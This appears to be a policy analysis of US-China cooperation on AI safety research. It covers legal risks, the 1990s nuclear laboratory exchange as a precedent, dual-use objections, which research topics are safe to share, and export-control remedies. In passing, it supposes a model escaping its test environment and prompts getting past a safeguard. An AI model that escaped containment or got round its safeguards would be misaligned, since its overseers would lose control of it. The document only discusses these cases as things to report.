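The only direct evidence on joint AI safety research comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They tallied the countries of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers. China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and remained first through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

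China therefore kept its lead throughout the China Initiative, which makes a collapse in joint work unlikely, but the figures are consistent with a smaller decline. China could have stayed first while its share fell, or while joint papers grew more slowly than they would have without the investigations. Also, papers published in 2022 often come from projects that began years earlier. The figures end before Commerce listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and before NSF announced its ban on work with listed institutions.

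Researchers could look for a smaller effect with the kind of comparison economists have used for the life sciences, but so few AI safety papers date from those years that the results might be too uncertain to be useful.

Private talks have continued. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that R. David Edelman has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, so he took part both during and after the China Initiative. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, cites a count of 12 unofficial AI safety dialogues between China and the West.

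When these talks fail, people who know them well blame politics. Kimmel cites China's suspension of several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on an emergency line. MacCarthy and Schonander say the governments' 2024 AI meeting in Geneva went badly because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

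Neither account mentions fear of prosecution. That counts against the idea that legal risk is the main obstacle to official dialogue, but it reveals little about academics, who face different risks. A survey of current participants would also miss anyone who stayed away because of the law, so a useful survey would include researchers who declined an invitation.

The argument from precedent is therefore strongest for joint research by university scientists and weakest for talks with official backing. Companies fall in between, because they can afford good advice but often have little reason to take even a small risk.

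### The nuclear laboratory exchange

In the 1990s, the main US nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated with Chinese nuclear institutes on safety and security. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's account by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and first visited China in March 1994. He found that safety and security practices were lax or missing at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing.

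That July the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up contacts between the two countries' scientists, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Hecker adds that the request followed more than a decade of visits and a proposal from the laboratories.

Officials controlled the exchange closely. An oversight group from several agencies, including the Defense Department and the White House science office (OSTP), checked that the scientists' contacts fitted US policy on China. The State Department at first limited the work to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Hecker had wanted broader scientific cooperation and thought the controls made the Americans lose their close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. The programme still held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 the two sides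 spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard nuclear material and keep track of it.

The House created the Cox committee that same month. Its report alleged that visits by Chinese scientists made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists for secrets. Di Capua, writing from the Livermore laboratory, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that everyone involved had recognised this risk from the start and acted to reduce it, and that the committee had not discussed those precautions.

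The programme broke down despite the precautions. Congress and federal agencies strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese, and China broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further, calling for a legislative "tourniquet" on visits by foreign scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation*.

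Hecker and Di Capua were defending their own laboratories, and the concern about espionage was well founded. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified information on American nuclear weapons by spying, and that this had probably sped up parts of its later weapons development. The panel also saw potential value in the scientific contacts, for safety and for preventing the spread of weapons, and wanted a separate assessment of them. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, and there is no public proof that China stole secrets through the exchange.

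Restarting the programme was harder than starting it. In the mid-2000s the Chinese general responsible for nuclear weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the weapons laboratories, persuaded the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The general never received the letter, and Hecker writes that the exchange between the weapons laboratories has still not recovered.

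Some contacts survived. John Lewis, a political scientist at Stanford, kept his ties with China's nuclear organisations, and the US National Academies continued to meet Chinese weapons scientists. American laboratories also resumed work with China's civilian institutes, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed reviving the laboratory exchange with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

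In this case the two governments stopped the scientists, whereas the chilling effect in the argument from precedent involves scientists drifting away because they misread the rules. The case shows that official approval and careful controls may not protect an exchange once politicians connect it with spying. AI safety talks could end the same way if American investigators accused a Chinese participant of stealing a model. The survival of Lewis's contacts is more encouraging, because it suggests that university experts can keep talking after laboratories have to stop.

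### When safety research is also capability research

Some people would welcome less contact. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable, and gives three examples:

- **Human feedback.** Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.
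- **Tests of hacking ability.** A test that measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack can also serve as training material for that skill.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers study a model's inner workings to check whether it is safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

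RAND also worries that better safety technology might lead Chinese commanders to trust their AI more and put it into weapons before it was reliable enough. American officials had a similar fear about permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better locks, and they did not share the technology. The United States had shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. When Chinese specialists asked for help with them in the 1980s, the Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

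RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries on their own, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument has become stronger since RAND published it in January 2025, because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Kimmel reports that critics of the talks also object on political grounds, arguing that Beijing gives up little in negotiations and benefits from drawing them out. Chinese officials may also use familiar words in a different sense. When Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may partly mean technology that foreigners cannot control.

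The dual-use objection justifies keeping certain techniques secret, but it is a poor defence of vague rules, which deter the most frightened people rather than those with the most dangerous information. An interpretability result is equally useful to a Chinese developer whether the researcher who shares it was born in Ohio or Beijing. But the 2021 survey by the Committee of 100 found that Chinese scientists were far more likely than others to fear government surveillance. Clearer rules on seminars are unlikely to make a difference to a spy who already intends to break the law.

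Broad restrictions can also fail to achieve their purpose. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the United States for years banned exports of the stronger encryption that banks needed. European suppliers met the demand using published or independently developed knowledge, and American companies lost much of the market. Restricting AI safety methods that are already widely known could have the same result, though the example is less relevant to a technique that only one laboratory has.

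Fear of prosecution also deprives the United States of information it could gain through contact. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, visits to China's nuclear test site taught Americans about its geology and the depth of its tunnels, which helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official, argues that Americans can learn from AI talks too.

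### Which topics are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of AI safety research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about hardware or security; a partner might build in a hidden way to cheat | Easier |
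| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A country might shape the rules to suit its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner might use it to build more capable models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing jointly whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance might help a rival improve its own | Harder |

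Verification is relatively easy to discuss because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed countries to fly over each other's territory only with cameras and sensors of an agreed quality. Protocols are even easier to discuss because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows.

The categories are broad, and some evaluations are much safer than others. Two countries can compare ways of testing models for false or biased statements without revealing anything about weapons or power grids. They could also work on making test results more reliable, for example by checking whether the questions were in a model's training data.

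RAND is more cautious and would avoid technical subjects, at least at first, in favor of topics such as risk management, incident reporting and warning signs. Americans might learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of it. MacCarthy and Schonander would go further and have government experts exchange testing methods and techniques for keeping models under control.

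The two countries also say they worry about some of the same things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They found strong agreement on the need to give users information about AI systems, and at least moderate agreement on every major risk they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before the Trump administration cancelled President Biden's main order on AI. Agreement in these documents also does not make a topic safe to discuss in detail.

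The topics that negotiators value most are not always the safest. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety to rate 12 topics by importance and by the chance of progress. The topics with the highest combined ratings included the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and threats from terrorists and other non-state groups. Detailed tests on these subjects could help an attacker. The panel was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but its preferences are plausible because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

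Officials could partly resolve the conflict by discussing the danger without sharing the test that revealed it. An American could tell a Chinese counterpart that a type of safeguard had failed and how the developer had fixed it, but leave out the prompts that got past the safeguard. That would be enough to warn the other side, but probably not enough to let them check the claim.

A topic with low political risk can still carry legal risk. Cooperation on verification may require detailed knowledge of advanced chips, which export controls restrict more tightly than most AI research. A university team could therefore choose the topic that policy experts consider safest and still need a licence.

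### Five ways to lower the risk

Each remedy deals with only some of the laws that apply to an exchange.

| Remedy | Who could adopt it | Bans tied to federal money | Export controls | Charges over undisclosed Chinese ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish first | Researchers and their employers | No help | Frees the published material | No help |
| Add a third-country partner | Research teams | Meets the Wolf Amendment, but not OMB's proposed rule | No help | No help |
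| Certify in advance | NASA and OSTP now; other agencies if Congress agreed | Lifts the Wolf ban for one activity | No help | Little help |
| Issue written guidance | Each agency | Clarifies | Clarifies | Clarifies what to disclose |
| Exempt safety work as Commerce exempted standards work | Commerce | No help | Frees low-level information | No help |

**Publishing first** needs no government permission, although company employees need their employer's. It gives the clearest legal protection of the five, because export controls do not apply to published information. It can also make the research more trustworthy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, so that neither country could easily hide a way to cheat.

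However, publication gives the method to everyone, including the Chinese military and criminals. It would also make secret test questions useless, and it is too slow for urgent warnings. People who accept RAND's objection may prefer a confidential conversation with one trusted laboratory to a public paper, even though the paper carries less legal risk.

**A third-country partner** makes a project multilateral, which usually allows NASA-funded researchers to take part under the Wolf Amendment. Such projects already exist in AI safety. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international scientific report on advanced AI, whose interim version came out in May 2024. A joint test could use openly available software from Britain's or Singapore's AI safety programmes, so the American team would not have to send its own.

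Adding a third country to an exchange does not ease export controls, and it would not help under OMB's proposal. It also makes a sensitive conversation harder to keep private. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the most natural host, did not include China when it started in 2024. A partner who joins only to satisfy the rule could attract the kind of criticism that the House Select Committee on China has made of NASA-funded papers.

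**Advance certification** could give an exchange a written record that the government approved it. Only NASA and OSTP now have such a procedure, and it suits few AI discussions. Congress could let OSTP certify a year's programme of safety talks in one step. It could also replace the "no risk" test with a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks, which would be closer to the waiver in Representative Moolenaar's research security bill.

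The nuclear exchange shows both the value and the limits of prior approval. Years later the Bush administration confirmed that the cooperation had been legal, but approval had not protected it from political attack, and the officials who approved the work had also narrowed it. Researchers might avoid a certification system for AI because asking for certification draws attention, which is why NASA scientists seldom use theirs. If certification became customary, prosecutors or journalists might start to treat uncertified but lawful talks as suspicious.

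Written guidance is the easiest step the government could take. BIS could publish worked examples that explain whether a model's answers count as technical information and how withholding the test questions affects a paper's legal protection. NSF could define "collaboration" before it enforces its ban. The Justice Department could state that it will not treat attendance at a safety workshop as evidence of wrongdoing. NASA already tells its grantees that they may have general scientific discussions with Chinese researchers, and it would help if other agencies said the same.

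Clear guidance would help prosecutors as well as scientists, because researchers who ignored it could hardly claim that nobody had explained the rule, as Anming Hu could.

Agencies can withdraw guidance as easily as they issue it, and one agency's promise does not bind the others. Universities may also misstate the guidance, as the University of Tennessee did with NASA's rule. With precise guidance, researchers will sometimes find that they do need a licence, but at least they will know before the meeting.

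### Copying the rule for technical standards

BIS has already tried to solve a similar problem for technical standards. Its 2020 exemption was tied to Huawei. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to many other listed organisations, but not to those listed under certain other provisions, under which it had added more than 400 organisations since 2020. American companies still had to check which organisations were taking part and why each one was on the list.

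In July 2024 BIS changed its approach and exempted the activity, whoever takes part. The rule puts certain information and software outside the export regulations altogether. People often call it a licence exception, but a licence exception only allows an export that would otherwise need a licence.

The 2024 rule sets two conditions. First, the information or software must be low-sensitivity, which usually means it is either absent from the Commerce Department's list of sensitive items or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. The rule also covers specified encryption technology. Second, people must release the information or software while working on a standard that is already public or that they intend to publish. A standard counts as published even if readers have to pay for it, as long as any interested member of the public can get it.

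Some AI safety work may fit this BIS rule as written. The rule defines standards to include guidelines for common and repeated use, and its exemption covers checking whether a product meets a standard. If American and Chinese companies met to write a public standard for reporting AI incidents, an American engineer could probably share low-level, unpublished information needed for the drafting, even with someone from Zhipu. The engineer could not rely on the rule for a private conversation with Zhipu unrelated to a standard.

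Commerce could write a similar exemption for AI safety. It would not need Congress, and export control law lets it issue such a rule without first asking for public comments. Verification methods and incident protocols would be the obvious place to start, because researchers already judge them easier to share. Tests that reveal how to make a model better at hacking would stay under export controls.

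The requirement to publish would exclude some of the most useful material. One organisation told BIS that under the 2022 exemption it was missing urgent information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, because sharing it did not count as standards work. The final definition still requires a link to a standard. An AI safety exemption with the same condition would not cover a confidential warning that a model had escaped its test environment, unless Commerce added a separate provision for emergencies.

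Commerce would also have to define safety narrowly. Training a chatbot on human feedback is both a safety technique and one of the main ways to make it useful, so a company could claim the exemption for ordinary product development. A list of approved subjects would limit such abuse, but officials would have to revise it as the research changed.

The political case for an AI safety exemption would be harder to make than the case for the standards rule. BIS justified that rule mainly by arguing that if Americans stayed out of standards work, foreign companies would write the specifications that American products had to meet. It judged this a greater threat to national security than the release of low-level technology. An AI safety exemption's benefit would be a lower chance of a serious accident in either country, which is harder to measure than lost sales and has no industry lobbying for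 it.
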